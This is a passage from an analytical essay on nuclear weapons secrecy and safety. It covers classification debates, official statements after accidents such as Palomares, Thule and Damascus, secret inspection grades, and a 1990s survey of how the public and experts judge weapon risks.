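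Leaks are faster. Cheney took the W69 off alert bombers 16 days after the *Washington Post* first reported the problem. In August 2007 the Air Force mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, where they sat unguarded for hours. Officers told the *Military Times* newspapers, and the incident eventually led to major changes in the Air Force's leadership. But leakers choose what to reveal, and readers usually can't see the rest of the file.

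### What insiders could not read

Stevens wrote his history for others in the nuclear weapons programme. He wanted it to circulate widely among them, so he drafted it as Official Use Only, the lowest level of restriction. During reviews he learned that it was too detailed for that level. He explains in his preface that he therefore produced two versions, a classified one and a "pared down" one for general use. He recommended the classified version to anyone with access, because it had more detail and "the outcomes of certain contentious but classified events".

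The Department of Energy then classified the pared-down version too, as Secret. The National Security Archive questions whether the passages the department withheld are truly sensitive, given that Stevens had prepared this version for wide distribution. An author can misjudge what an enemy could learn from his work, and Stevens seems to have accepted the classification of the full version. But classifying the pared-down version defeated the purpose of having two. Engineers who joined the programme later had a harder time finding out why their predecessors had made certain choices and which warnings officials had ignored.

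Secrecy only partly explains why accident reports failed to reach engineers. Carlson, Stevens and Peurifoy all did secret work, yet they did not get all the accident records they needed. The military held the records and nobody made sure that Sandia received them, which could happen in an organisation with no secrets. But secrecy made the gap harder to notice, because engineers could not ask for a list they didn't know existed, and no journalist or academic was in a position to mention it.

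The Air Force still has to decide how much its units should learn about one another's mistakes. Teams from headquarters visit each nuclear unit to look for problems. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Staff Assistance Visit Program* (2024), the teams give no grades, and the service's safety centre summarises trends in their findings twice a year without naming any unit. The 2024 revision also dropped a requirement for separate "crossfeed" reports. Leaving out names probably makes crews more willing to let visitors see their mistakes, but it may also remove details that would help another base recognise the same problem.

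### What outsiders see

People outside the programme see a selection of the record, often decades late. Even the government's safety standard was secret at first. Stevens's list of appendices shows that the 1968 letter in which Walske set the limit of one in a million was classified, and that officials released it later. Until then, the government could assure people that its weapons met strict standards without saying what they were.

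Only a small group of specialists knew about some dangers. In 1960, Los Alamos scientists considered whether an accidental explosion in one weapon could set off others stored or carried beside it, a risk called the popcorn problem. They returned to the question in 1975, when a letter to officials in Washington admitted that "there may be a problem". The National Security Archive notes that outsiders have discussed the popcorn problem in British weapons but know little about the American debate.

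Readers of a censored document also can't tell whether a deletion protects a sensitive detail, such as the design of a switch, or hides an unflattering remark about an official. The Department of Energy cut much of the section on the Goldsboro accident from the published copy of Stevens's history, although a year earlier it had released Sandia's detailed 1961 reports on the same accident. It had previously published one of those reports only with massive cuts. The passages missing from Stevens's history may contain something that is not in the reports. Outsiders can sometimes recognise an unnecessary deletion by comparing two releases, but only after the second one appears.

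People who live near a secret plant may not know what to ask about. The Rocky Flats plant near Denver made plutonium pits, but residents believed it made household chemicals, Pearce (2018) writes in *Lies About Nuclear Weapons Changed the Way We Think*. Nobody told them that a fire at the plant had showered them with plutonium.

### The case for secrecy

A country that wants nuclear weapons has to choose among many materials and designs, and one published result can save it years of work. Mark and Scher (2025) give an example in *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study of whether the government could classify AI research. In 1940, before the American bomb programme began, physicists led by Leo Szilard started to withhold papers that might help Nazi Germany. One of these papers contained a measurement showing that graphite would work very well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists measured graphite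 themselves, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. The withheld paper might have saved them from this serious mistake, but the German programme had other troubles too, so nobody can be sure that withholding it changed the outcome.

This argument also applies to some safety information, because a full explanation of a flaw can reveal how to design a bomb. To explain exactly why a nuclear artillery shell isn't one-point safe, an engineer would have to describe its core and the explosive around it. Those details would interest anyone trying to build a small nuclear weapon.

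Details of safeguards could also help a thief or a disloyal soldier. Although Stevens complained about officials' empty reassurances, he wanted more secrecy here. He worried that the manuals and training for military crews were thorough enough to teach someone how to misuse a weapon, and he recommended removing unnecessary details and giving the manuals to fewer people. A safety review of the Polaris A-3 submarine missile found that a knowledgeable crew member could have launched it by tampering with metal shields around its firing circuits. The Navy eventually had to spend millions of dollars on changes across the fleet. Secrecy about such a flaw often needs to last only until it is fixed. Publishing this one before the repairs would have been reckless, but Stevens could describe it in his history because the danger had passed.

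Keeping the locations of nuclear weapons secret helps protect them because an attacker has to find them first, but it is a poor substitute for physical security. In 2014 anti-nuclear activists easily got through the perimeter of Volkel Air Base, a NATO weapons depot in the Netherlands.

### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 a court had to decide whether the born-secret rule applied to a journalist who had never seen a secret document. Howard Morland had put together an account for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, of how a hydrogen bomb works. He wanted to show that secrecy was keeping citizens out of the debate about nuclear weapons. The government sued to stop publication. On 9 March Judge Robert Warren imposed a temporary ban, and later that month he imposed a longer one, which he explained in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren 1979).

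Warren recognized that wrongly banning the article would violate the freedom of the press, but he wrote that wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, he saw "no plausible reason" why the public needed technical details of the bomb for an informed debate.

In sworn statements excerpted in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, the expert witnesses disagreed about how much the article would help another country build a hydrogen bomb. One wrote that it would spare such a country "a substantial investment of time and resources". Another wrote that a topic in dispute was in "every thermodynamics or statistical mechanics text" that physics students used. Censors deleted the name of the topic, so readers of his statement could not check this.

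Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, had a similar difficulty because the court order prevented him from telling an audience whether a *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter's article about hydrogen bombs was accurate. In remarks that Minnesota Public Radio (1979) recorded, Knoll said the reporter had spent a week in public libraries and written the article without contacting the magazine. Knoll's side submitted the article as evidence in its appeal.

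In June Warren held a closed hearing on the magazine's request to lift the ban, and he denied the request. In September other publications printed similar information and the government dropped the case, so the appeals court never ruled on whether the born-secret rule was constitutional.

The ban failed to keep the information secret, and there is no public evidence that Morland's article helped any country build a hydrogen bomb. But a government that had used the article probably wouldn't say so, and Warren had to decide on the ban before anyone could know whether the article would help. Mark and Scher explain that to stop a publication in advance, the government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Instructions for a hydrogen bomb come closer to meeting that test than almost anything else a magazine could print.

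Most safety information falls far short of the standard for silencing a publisher. Officials need much weaker grounds to withhold their own records, but Judge Warren's distinction between technical details and public debate is still useful. Citizens can understand that a single switch prevented a nuclear explosion in North Carolina without learning how to build the bomb. Experts need technical details to check whether the replacement switches are better, which is why the Drell panel had access to secret designs.

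### What the critics say

In 1997 a bipartisan commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan described secrecy as a form of government regulation. Citizens can read most regulations and object to them, but they cannot see how far secrecy limits what they may know. The commission concluded that agencies classified too much for too long, and that this weakened the protection of important secrets because staff stopped taking the labels seriously. It wanted Congress to set the rules for classification by law and to require most secrets to be declassified after ten years unless an agency could justify keeping them secret.

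Congress did not pass such a law. A law would probably not be enough by itself, since Restricted Data has rested on one since 1946 and is among the hardest kinds of secret to release. The expiry date was more promising, because it would make officials justify a secret again after the original reason for it might have disappeared.

In his essay *Removing Knowledge* (2004), Peter Galison, a historian of science at Harvard, estimated that the government's classified writing was several times larger than the open literature in libraries. The estimate is rough, and most of those pages have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. But with so much classified, it is hard to believe that officials have weighed the value of every secret they keep.

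In *Restricted Data* (2021), Wellerstein traces how scientists and officials built nuclear secrecy through a series of choices, many of which they disputed at the time. He rejects the popular idea that there is one "secret" of the bomb. To build one, a country also needs nuclear material, factories and people with practical experience, none of which a publication can supply. This weakens the claim that any single disclosure would be disastrous, but a country that has the factories may still save time by reading about a design that works.

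Moynihan, Galison and Wellerstein's criticism of secrecy is more persuasive about records that would not help anyone build, steal or find a weapon. They do not show that the government should publish its bomb designs.

### Secret inspection grades

Inspectors regularly test whether military units can store, guard, move and load nuclear weapons safely. For decades the public could learn the overall result, though not the sensitive details. In August 2013, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force's Global Strike Command had announced a failed inspection at the 341st Missile Wing in Montana. The wing was responsible for 150 of the country's 450 Minuteman III missiles. The command blamed "tactical-level errors" in one exercise, and its head, Lieutenant General Jim Kowalski, said a failed inspection did not mean the nuclear arsenal was at risk.

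Results like this one were a starting point for an Associated Press series on security lapses, poor training and low morale in the missile force. According to CBS News, in *AP: U.S. nuclear inspection results now concealed* (2017), the series prompted Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel to order two reviews. The Pentagon published the independent review, which found deep-rooted problems. It kept secret the internal review, which recommended restricting the release of inspection results.

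On 10 March 2017 the Joint Chiefs of Staff revised their non-public instruction on nuclear inspections. The overall grade of any nuclear surety inspection dated 15 March 2017 or later is now classified at least Confidential. The change came to light in June, when an Air Force personnel office published a notice by Pons, *Nuclear Inspection grade restricted in evaluation, decoration and award comments*, which warned staff to leave the grades out of performance reports and award nominations. Aftergood (2017) noted in *USAF Upgrades Secrecy of Nuclear Weapons Inspections* that the rule covers passes as well as failures.

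Officials said they wanted to hide vulnerabilities from adversaries and that the Air Force was adopting the Navy's existing policy. An attacker could learn from a failing grade which base was weak before the unit had corrected the problem. That would justify delaying the announcement until the unit passes a new inspection, but it does not explain why a passing grade should be secret. The Pentagon has never claimed that reporting on the grades compromised security. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists told Aftergood that the change looked "handy" for hiding embarrassing failures.

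A better argument for secret grades than the one officials gave is that public grades add to the pressure to look perfect, which may lead people to hide their mistakes. In January 2014 the Air Force revealed that dozens of missile officers at the Montana base had been involved in cheating on proficiency tests. A secret grade can still damage a commander's career, so secrecy removes only some of the pressure. The ungraded staff visits seem a better way to encourage honesty, and they do not require the Air Force to hide its formal inspection results.

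Civilian regulators publish the results of security inspections without revealing the details. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees commercial power plants and the private factories that handle highly enriched uranium. Its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* (2025) explains that the law requires it to report to Congress on these inspections every year, in both classified and unclassified form. The inspections include simulated attacks. A commission announcement, reposted as Three Mile Island Alert's *NRC Publishes Annual Report to Congress on Security Inspections*, states that the report discusses the publicly available results while the details of security findings remain secret. Nuclear weapons are more attractive targets than power plants, so the military may need to wait longer before publishing or give less detail, but it could still publish how many units passed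 each year.

The military still appears to keep its inspection grades secret, so citizens cannot find out whether a unit passed. As of late 2026, there is no sign that the Pentagon plans to publish the grades again. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), which contains its general rules for keeping the weapons safe and secure, is on a public website.

Officials have also objected to openness for reasons that have little to do with attackers. Two days before the Joint Chiefs revised their instruction, General John Hyten, who commanded the country's nuclear forces, told a House committee, "I hate the fact that cost estimates show up in the press". The Federation of American Scientists published the exchange. In August 2026 the Pentagon ended public reports on its weapons testing in general. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight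 concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that officials defended cuts to the independent testing office as saving money.

The reasons for keeping bomb designs secret are weak reasons for hiding how well the military looks after the bombs. An inspection grade cannot help anyone build a weapon, and it helps a thief only if it points to a weakness that still exists. Secrecy about design is a reason to be more open about management, because people who cannot examine the weapons have to judge the organisations that look after them. Inspection results are some of the most useful evidence they could have. Stevens wrote that when a safety review finds a fault, the people responsible should admit it "in an open way", even if it embarrasses their agency.

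## What governments told the public about accidents and failures

Officials were rarely as open about accidents as Stevens wanted. Most of what they told the public was true but left out facts that people living nearby needed. Some of it was false, though not always deliberately, because officials sometimes spoke before they knew what had happened.

### Planning to reassure

Governments began planning what to say about accidents long before most of them happened. In 1958 Fred Iklé, a sociologist at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, led a secret study called *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*. He warned the Air Force not to take comfort from its clean record and recommended coded locks on weapons and better psychological screening of crews.

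Iklé, who in secret was unusually frank about the danger of an accidental detonation, also thought that one might turn the public and America's allies against nuclear weapons. In his work for RAND, which included a follow-up paper in 1959, he advised officials to appoint a board of inquiry of senior officers and civilian experts, which would take months to report. Meanwhile, officials should give newspapers plenty of facts about relief and rebuilding, because interest in these would soon crowd out news of death and damage. A serious investigation does take months, but Iklé valued the delay partly because it would hold back harmful information until people cared less about it.

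In 1964 two films prompted the Air Force to defend its controls in public. In *Dr. Strangelove* a deranged general sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union, and in *Fail-Safe* an electronic fault sends a squadron to Moscow. Both films carried a notice saying that, according to the Air Force, its safeguards would prevent such events. The Air Force also made a documentary, *SAC Command Post*, which stressed the president's control over the bombers, but apparently never showed it to the public.

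The Air Force had a good reply to *Fail-Safe*, because its bombers turned back at a holding point unless they received a coded order to go on. A broken radio would therefore bring them home. Its reply to *Dr. Strangelove* was weaker, because in 1959 Eisenhower had approved instructions that let some senior commanders use nuclear weapons if an attack prevented them from reaching him. His successors kept these instructions, and the public did not see the documents for decades. The Strategic Air Command's bombers also had no coded locks on their weapons until the 1970s, so the safeguards depended heavily on crews obeying the rules.

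In October 2025, the Missile Defense Agency, which develops the Pentagon's interceptors, prepared an internal memo to correct what it considered false assumptions in another film, Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite*. In the film, American interceptors fail to stop a single nuclear missile heading for Chicago, and an official puts their chance of a hit at 61 percent. In the memo, which Bloomberg obtained, the agency said the interceptors had hit their targets in every test for more than a decade.

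That was true, but there had been only four such tests. If the film's figure were right, the chance of four hits in a row would be

0.61⁴ ≈ 0.14

or about one in seven, so the agency's perfect record hardly refutes the film. Since testing began in 1999, the interceptors have hit their targets in a little more than half of the tests. Critics could point this out within days because the agency had announced the result of each test. In 1964 nobody outside the government could check the Air Force's claims about who was able to order an attack.

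### Palomares

On 17 January 1966, a B-52 on airborne alert collided with a tanker over the coast of southern Spain, killing seven of the eleven men on the two aircraft. The bomber was carrying four hydrogen bombs. Three fell around the farming village of Palomares, where the high explosive in two of them detonated and scattered plutonium. The fourth fell into the sea.

News of the Palomares accident travelled quickly inside the American government. *Palomares Summary Report* (Place, Cobb and Defferding, 1975), an official history for the Pentagon, records that the military's nuclear accident centre in New Mexico heard about it after two hours. The American ambassador, Angier Biddle Duke, told the Spanish Foreign Ministry what he knew. President Johnson learned over breakfast that four hydrogen bombs were involved, and telephoned the secretary of defense to ask whether one might explode.

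The public learned much less. On 20 January the Air Force admitted that the bomber had carried "unarmed nuclear armament", and said that surveys had found no danger to public health. This reassurance was premature at best, because the surveys had barely begun and searchers had already found plutonium around the two broken bombs.

Officials did not admit that a bomb was missing, although reporters could see the Navy searching off the coast. According to Unredacted's *Nuclear weapons accidents simply a fact of life* (2013), Air Force press officers could say only that they had not yet found "the thing that is not a bomb". Time's *Spain*, a news report from that March, explained that Washington was waiting for Spain to speak first, while the Spanish government was unsure what to say. The two governments announced the loss about 44 days after the crash. In its statement, the United States also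 admitted that plutonium had scattered on land, and correctly said that there had been no nuclear explosion.

Even the American embassy had trouble finding out what was happening. Earl Wilson, its information chief, described the first days in an interview published by ADST, an oral-history archive of American diplomats. He and Ambassador Duke found the military's contingency plan irrelevant. When Wilson telephoned the air base on Duke's behalf to ask for copies of its cables, a colonel refused. The embassy had to rely on the Associated Press, whose local reporter had found one of the two telephones in Palomares. The military also barred foreign correspondents from the area. Wilson objected that the search fleet had nothing secret to protect except the bomb on the seabed.

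Duke went swimming near Palomares in March to calm rumours that the lost bomb would poison the Mediterranean, and newspapers around the world printed the photograph. Wilson called the idea "a stroke of genius". It was a reasonable response to fears about the sea, but the plutonium was on land, where it had contaminated 490 acres, and farmers could learn nothing about their fields from the swim.

The Navy recovered the fourth bomb on 7 April. At the urging of Wilson and others, the Pentagon let journalists photograph it before shipping it home. Brookings' *The Palomares Broken Arrow, January 1966* describes one of the pictures as among the first published of an American hydrogen bomb. The photographs were much better evidence than the swim, because people could see for themselves that the Navy had found the bomb.

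Official accounts still describe the clean-up more favourably than the evidence supports. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Public Health Risk Assessment* says that the Defense Department "remediated the site within weeks". According to ADST, crews removed the worst soil from 5.4 acres, about 1 percent of the contaminated land, and filled about 6,000 barrels for burial in South Carolina. They ploughed under much of the remaining contamination. Half a century later, several areas were still contaminated and fenced off, according to a New York Times investigation that Transcend reposted.

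The Energy Department also says that Spanish scientists have given villagers complete physical examinations every year since 1966. The Times found that the United States provided little money for this work for decades, and that the scientists often used broken or outdated equipment until the 1980s. Both accounts could be true, since the scientists could have examined villagers every year with poor equipment.

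The Americans who cleaned up the plutonium received similar reassurance. The New York Times' *Decades Later, Sickness Among Airmen After a Hydrogen Bomb Accident* (2016) reports that their superiors, if they said anything about the work, usually told them "Don't worry". When some of the men later fell ill and asked for compensation, the Department of Veterans Affairs relied on Air Force records, according to which the accident had harmed no one. In a January 2014 memo, listed on Air Force Medicine's website, the Air Force moved to worst-case estimates of the men's exposure, but many were still struggling to win their claims two years later. Veterans then sued the Pentagon for the records, according to The Day's *Air Force veterans involved in 1966 nuclear cleanup sue Pentagon*. In 2022 Congress passed a law that lets them claim for certain cancers without proving how much radiation they received.

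### Thule and the Danish promise

After a B-52 crashed near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968, the Pentagon announced within about a day that the plane had carried nuclear weapons. The announcement was awkward for Denmark, which governed Greenland and had told its citizens since 1957 that it would not allow nuclear weapons on Danish territory in peacetime. The Danish government said that this policy covered Greenland and its airspace, and that American bombers did not fly over the island with nuclear weapons. In fact, the Strategic Air Command had kept a nuclear-armed bomber near Thule around the clock.

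Some Danish leaders had known since 1957 that Denmark's policy against nuclear weapons was not being applied to Greenland. That year the American ambassador asked Prime Minister H. C. Hansen whether he would want to know if the United States stored nuclear weapons there. Hansen replied in a secret letter that the question did not call for any comment from him. The Americans took this as permission and kept nuclear weapons at Thule from 1958 to 1965.

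After the crash, the two governments renegotiated in secret. According to Unredacted, the Americans wanted to restore their rights to fly over Greenland and store nuclear weapons there, but had to accept that both would need "prior consultations". The Danish government kept stating its anti-nuclear policy in public, and Washington refused to comment. The Danish public learned of Hansen's letter only in 1995. The disclosure caused a scandal, and the government commissioned a historical inquiry and paid compensation to Danes who had worked at Thule around the time of the crash.

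Denmark's statement about overflights was false. The United States stayed silent, which was not a lie but left the statement uncorrected and kept Danish voters from learning that their government was not enforcing its own policy.

Long secrecy also made it harder to refute a later and less plausible story, suggested by a BBC report, that one of the four bombs had never been found. In 2009 the Danish scholar Svend Aage Christensen concluded that all four bombs had been destroyed, and that searchers had been looking for a piece of uranium about the size of a marshal's baton from one bomb's second stage. Unredacted finds his argument convincing. It also notes that censors removed two passages about Thule from a State Department history of the accidents, and one of those passages may concern the missing part.

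### A bomb lost near Japan

On 5 December 1965, a fighter-bomber rolled off an elevator on the aircraft carrier USS *Ticonderoga* and sank in about 16,000 feet of water with its pilot and a hydrogen bomb. The carrier was sailing from Vietnam to the Japanese port of Yokosuka.

The public first heard of the loss in 1981, when the Defense Department released its list of 32 accidents. The entry did not name the ship and placed the accident more than 500 miles from land. In 1989 two researchers, William Arkin and Joshua Handler, used Navy records to show that the accident had happened about 80 miles from Japan's Ryukyu Islands. The Pentagon then confirmed the loss.

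The stated distance was therefore false, whether through carelessness or intent. If the compilers were measuring from a mainland, they should have said so, since people live on the Ryukyus. The true position was also politically sensitive. The carrier was heading to a Japanese port with hydrogen bombs on board, although Japanese governments had long assured their citizens that American ships did not bring nuclear weapons into the country's ports.

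Other entries on the list are accurate but bland. In 1958 a B-47 accidentally dropped a bomb without its nuclear core on Mars Bluff, South Carolina, and the high explosive detonated. The Defense Department's summary mentions "property damage", but according to Unredacted, the explosion destroyed a family's house and damaged five others and a church.

### The Damascus explosion

On 18 September 1980, an airman working on a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy socket, which punctured a fuel tank. The missile exploded early the next morning. The blast killed one airman, injured 21 others and threw the missile's nine-megaton warhead out of the silo.

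The Air Force would neither confirm nor deny that there had been a warhead. According to Schlosser's *Command and Control*, Defense Secretary Harold Brown at first refused to tell even Vice President Walter Mondale, who was in Arkansas for a political convention, but gave way when Mondale insisted. When a convoy drove the warhead away a few days later, officials still would not say what was in the container. The Defense Department's 1981 list finally confirmed that the missile had carried a nuclear warhead, and that it had been recovered intact without radioactive contamination.

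The locations of the Titan silos were well known and the missiles carried only nuclear warheads, so the silence hid very little from the Soviet Union. It was a greater problem for state and local officials, who had to decide how far to evacuate people without knowing whether a warhead might be lying in a ditch outside the silo.

Hans Mark, the secretary of the Air Force, called the Titan II a perfectly safe system to operate and compared it to a Boeing 747. The public record already showed that this was false. Fifty-three workers had died in a fire at a Titan silo in Arkansas in 1965, and two airmen had died after a leak in Kansas in 1978.

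### The failed Trident test

In June 2016 the British submarine HMS *Vengeance* fired an unarmed Trident missile off Florida, and the missile went off course. MPs had not been told about this reliability failure when they voted on 18 July, by 472 to 117, to replace the submarines that carry these missiles.

In January 2017 the *Sunday Times* revealed that a British Trident missile test had failed. In a television interview that day, Prime Minister Theresa May declined four times to say whether she had known about the failure when she urged MPs to vote for the new submarines. Her office later confirmed that she had been told about the test. The Ministry of Defence said that the submarine and its crew had passed their own tests, and that it had absolute confidence in the deterrent. The claim about the submarine and crew may well have been true, because a crew can do everything correctly and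 still launch a faulty missile, but the ministry had not answered the public's questions about the missile.

The failure should probably not have changed many votes. The Trident II had succeeded in more than 150 earlier tests, and the MPs were deciding whether to build submarines that would last for decades. But the government had publicised earlier British successes. If it announces only the successful tests, the public will see a perfect record however often the missile fails. When another British Trident test failed in January 2024, the news again came from a newspaper, although this time the ministry quickly acknowledged an "anomaly".

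### The nuclear test veterans' records

Britain's nuclear tests were deliberate explosions, not accidents, but they also led to a dispute about what the government knew and disclosed. More than 22,000 people took part in the tests between 1952 and 1967. Many later blamed radiation for their illnesses and asked for the results of their blood and urine tests. In May 2024 the Ministry of Defence told Parliament that it "does not withhold" veterans' medical records. That November, the defence secretary repeated that nothing was being withheld but ordered a search, according to the BBC's *Defence secretary to seek 'missing' nuclear test records*.

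The Royal Air Force's Air Historical Branch looked for the files of 316 men. It found medical records for only 65, of which 34 contained blood counts, according to its report *The Nuclear Test Veteran Record Discovery Exercise*. Officials had mistakenly destroyed six of the files in 2023. Many airmen had probably never had blood tests, because the RAF did not think they were at risk. A 1957 document gives one reason for testing as excluding men who were already ill and being able to prove this if anyone later claimed damages.

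In September 2026 Tobias Ellwood, a former defence minister, accused the Ministry of Defence of "an absolute cover-up". He said that some of what he had told Parliament, based on the ministry's briefings, was "a complete lie". The ministry replied that it had examined tens of thousands of documents and published its findings in full (Wilson, *Ministry of Defence withheld information about nuclear test veterans’ records, ex-minister claims*, BBC, 2026). In November the government announced an independent panel under Bishop James Jones. It promised an interim report in time for the 75th anniversary of the first British test, in October 2027 (Prime Minister's Office, *Nuclear test veterans and their families have waited too long*, 2026).

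It is not yet clear whether the ministry's assurance was false. Poor record-keeping could explain many of the gaps, but the historians who found them work for the ministry. The medical question is also open. In *PM statement on Nuclear Test Veterans*, Burnham (2026) told Parliament it was a fact that the veterans had unusually high rates of illness and had passed health problems on to their descendants. But a Brunel University study found no evidence of increased genetic damage in veterans' children, according to Chatham House's *The long ‘fight for justice’ of Britain’s nuclear test veterans* (2025).

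### Why officials held back

How long the public had to wait for a fuller account helps to separate the possible explanations.

| Statement or silence | Verdict | Time until a fuller account |
|---|---|---|
| No nuclear explosion at Palomares or Thule | True | None needed |
| Surveys found no danger to health at Palomares | False, or at best premature | About six weeks |
| No admission that a bomb was missing at Palomares | Incomplete | 44 days |
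| No nuclear flights over Greenland | False | 27 years |
| *Ticonderoga* accident more than 500 miles from land | False | Eight years |
| No confirmation of a warhead at Damascus | Incomplete | Months |
| Titan II perfectly safe | False | Contrary evidence already public |
| No announcement of the failed Trident test | Incomplete | Seven months |
| Interceptors hit in every test for over a decade | True but incomplete | Days |

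Ignorance can explain mistakes in the first hours or days after an accident. On the morning of the Palomares crash, nobody knew where the bombs had landed or what state they were in. But the president knew that day that there were four, and officials soon knew they had found only three, so ignorance cannot explain six weeks of silence.

The fear of causing panic had some justification. Tomatoes were Palomares's main source of income, bringing in about $250,000 a year, and alarm about radiation could put off buyers even if the crop was safe. Yet the silence seems to have made people more afraid. While officials refused to discuss the bomb, communist radio stations broadcast their own version to the villagers, and on 4 February about 600 people protested outside the American embassy in Madrid. Wilson spent those weeks urging Washington to be more open because he could see that the policy of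 silence was not working.

The need to protect alliances best explains the Spanish and Danish cases. American bombers needed foreign airspace and bases, and the United States risked losing access to them. After Palomares, Franco's government refused to allow more nuclear flights over Spain, calling them "out of the question" for the foreseeable future, according to Unredacted. In 1985 the State Department prepared its history of the two accidents to help embassies handle the next one better. An official wrote in the foreword that the damage to national security would depend largely on how well governments managed the emergency. That concern is sensible for a diplomat, but it can lead officials to treat public knowledge of an accident as part of the damage.

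The Air Force seems to have kept silent in Arkansas out of habit, following a rule that had lost its purpose. Alliances do not explain that silence, and they do not explain the Trident case well either, because the United States, which supplied the missile and hosted the test, already knew about the failure. The simplest explanation for the Trident case is that the government was protecting its reputation before an important vote, although no published document proves this. Officials may have worried that an announcement would encourage Britain's enemies, but they had been willing to publicise successful tests, and an enemy could learn something from those too.

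## What the public and the experts believe about safety

In the summer of 1993, interviewers at the University of New Mexico telephoned 1,301 American households and asked how likely an American nuclear weapon was to explode by accident. Over the next eight months, the researchers mailed the same question to members of the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a group that often criticises American nuclear policy, and to technical staff at four national laboratories. Each group's average answer was below the middle of the scale, but the laboratory staff's average was about half that of the other two groups.

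Laboratory staff's views on safety may reflect their greater knowledge of nuclear weapons. But staff also tend to trust the people who build the weapons, and some build them themselves. The survey was unusually detailed, and its figures support trust as an explanation more strongly than the accompanying analysis suggested.

### What the survey found

Sandia paid for the study. Jenkins-Smith, Herron and Barke (1994) say in *Public Perspectives of Nuclear Weapons in the Post-Cold War Environment* that they chose the UCS because its members were likely to be critical of nuclear weapons, and the laboratories because their staff were likely to be supportive. They took the UCS names from its Scientists' Action Network, which probably attracts the more active critics. About 55 percent of the UCS members they approached replied (1,155 people), as did 53 percent of the laboratory staff (1,226). Sixty-seven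 percent of the UCS members were Democrats, compared with 29 percent of the laboratory staff, and 48 percent of the laboratory staff were Republicans.

People rated the likelihood of two events on a scale from 0 ("not at all likely") to 10 ("highly likely"). The first was that American forces would use a nuclear weapon within 25 years without the president's authorisation. The second was that an accident involving an American weapon would cause an unintended nuclear explosion. The accident question set no time limit, so some people may have been thinking about the next few years and others about any time in the future.

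People also rated, from 0 to 10, the risk to society of testing, manufacturing, transporting, storing and dismantling nuclear weapons, and of storing the radioactive material left over. The researchers averaged all eight answers into a single risk index. *Public Perspectives on Nuclear Security* (Herron and Jenkins-Smith, 1998) reprinted many of the 1993–94 averages alongside those from a later survey.

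| Average rating, 1993–94 | Public | UCS members | Laboratory staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transporting nuclear weapons | 6.8 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| Storing existing weapons | 6.6 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| Dismantling weapons | 6.0 | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| Unauthorised use within 25 years | 4.1 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Risk index (all eight questions) | 6.2 | 5.9 | 3.0 |

These ratings are not probabilities, so someone who answered 4 did not necessarily believe there was a 40 percent chance of unauthorised use. If every weapon met the official limit of one in a million per accident, 0 would have been a sensible answer to the accident question, but nobody could prove that every weapon did. The survey therefore measures how far apart the groups were, but not which group was right.

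The index is also a poor measure of what people thought about accidental detonation, because six of its eight questions covered the general risks of making and keeping weapons. A person who rated storage as a high risk might have been worrying about leaks or theft. On the two questions about a weapon going off when it should not, every group was less worried than its index score suggests.

People seemed even less worried in the small discussion groups that the researchers held in June 1993 to help them write the survey questions. Members of the public, scientists who supported nuclear weapons and scientists who criticised them expressed "virtual unanimity" that American weapons were managed safely. The three groups had only 26 people in total, and the members of the public seem to have come mostly from Albuquerque, where Sandia has its headquarters. But the contrast with the survey suggests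 that people who are broadly satisfied with the safety of nuclear weapons may still choose a high number when a stranger asks them to rate the risk of moving one. When the researchers pressed the scientists to name the weakest link, both groups named the procedures for keeping weapons on alert, which had also worried Sandia's safety engineers in the case of the W69.

Large majorities of the public and the laboratory staff wanted the government to spend more on research to make existing weapons safer. Only a little over a third of the UCS members did, although they saw about twice as much risk as the laboratory staff. The UCS members may have doubted that the weapons laboratories would spend the money on safety, or they may have preferred to get rid of the weapons. The laboratory staff had a financial interest in more research.

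### Does knowledge explain the gap?

Jenkins-Smith and colleagues offered two explanations for the gap. The groups might have different ideologies, or laboratory staff might know more about how weapons are designed and guarded. In the second case, "more complete information about nuclear surety measures may reduce perceived risks" ("surety" covers safety, security and control). The second explanation would appeal to any laboratory that wanted to reassure the public, so it deserves a careful test.

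The researchers asked both groups of scientists to rate their own scientific knowledge of nuclear technology from 1 to 7. They did not ask the public. Scientists who claimed more knowledge did tend to see less risk, and the researchers fitted a straight line to the answers in each group:

UCS members: risk index = 6.6 − 0.16 × knowledge

Laboratory staff: risk index = 5.0 − 0.4 × knowledge

These lines show that knowledge explains little of the gap. Even laboratory employees who claimed the least knowledge would be expected to see less risk (about 4.6 on the risk index) than UCS members who claimed the most (about 5.5).

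Self-ratings are a weak measure, because people who feel comfortable with a technology may also feel that they understand it. In the survey's one factual test, people had to say which of ten countries had nuclear weapons. On average, UCS members got about 77 percent of the answers right, laboratory staff 75 percent and the public 62 percent. Only 22 percent of the public knew that Germany had no nuclear weapons of its own. The results give no sign that the laboratory staff were better informed than their critics, though the test did not cover weapon safety, such as how a bomb behaves in a fire.

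The survey answers give another reason to doubt that self-rated knowledge measures only knowledge. Laboratory staff who claimed to know more about nuclear technology thought nuclear weapons more useful to the country, while UCS members who claimed to know more thought them less useful. If learning about the technology only corrected people's mistakes, it should have moved both groups in the same direction. More likely, people on each side knew the arguments for their own position better.

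Scientists also drew different conclusions from evidence that was open to everyone. About 71 percent of laboratory staff, compared with 24 percent of UCS members, agreed that the rarity of serious accidents in America's management of nuclear energy was a strong argument that the technology was safe. The question concerned nuclear energy, but people disagree in the same way about whether the lack of an accidental nuclear detonation shows good design or good luck. Seventy percent of laboratory staff and 46 percent of UCS members thought that small doses of radiation probably did little harm. Yet only 28 percent of laboratory staff wanted safety standards to assume this, so many of those who believed it still wanted to allow for being wrong.

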